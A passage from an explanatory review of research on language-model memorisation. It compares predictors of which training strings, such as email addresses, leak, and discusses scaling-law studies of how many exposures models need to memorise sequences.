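| Copy count of 50 or more, for email addresses | 27% | 65% | 2% |
| Fully trained model of less than 1% of the size | 96% | 20% | About 1% |
| Loss and gradients at an early checkpoint | 11% (estimated) | 91% | 1.3% (assumed) |

The ranking of these predictors depends on the purpose. The tiny model is preferable to copy count for finding strings that are almost certain to leak, but not for catching every leak. The best predictors also require a model that takes nearly as much compute as the one being studied, whereas copy count requires only the training text.

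The ranking is uncertain because the tests used different models, strings and definitions of success. None of these studies compares copy count, a smaller model and measures of the text as predictors on the same strings. Noor and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison between copy count and privacy scores, but only for short personal details in fine-tuning.

None of these studies fits a single formula that combines copy count, predictability, length and model size. Prashanth and colleagues combined copy count with predictability but kept the length at 32 tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) varied repetitions, model size and prompt length together. A one-billion-parameter model needed about 64 exposures for substantial recall, and larger models needed fewer. The paper extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three, but the largest model it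 tested had eight billion parameters. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial sequences, argues that error should depend jointly on model size, training data, computing power, context length and sequence complexity. It presents this as a guide for future experiments and does not fit a formula.

Such a formula might also have to include when in training the copies appear. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained models on random sequences that appeared at different rates, and the models generally memorised the rarer sequences after fewer presentations. The paper's explanation is that memorising some sequences makes a model more efficient at memorising others, and a rare sequence accumulates its presentations later, when the model has become more efficient. The number of copies needed can therefore change within a single training run, even when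 the text has no grammar or meaning that could make one sequence easier than another.
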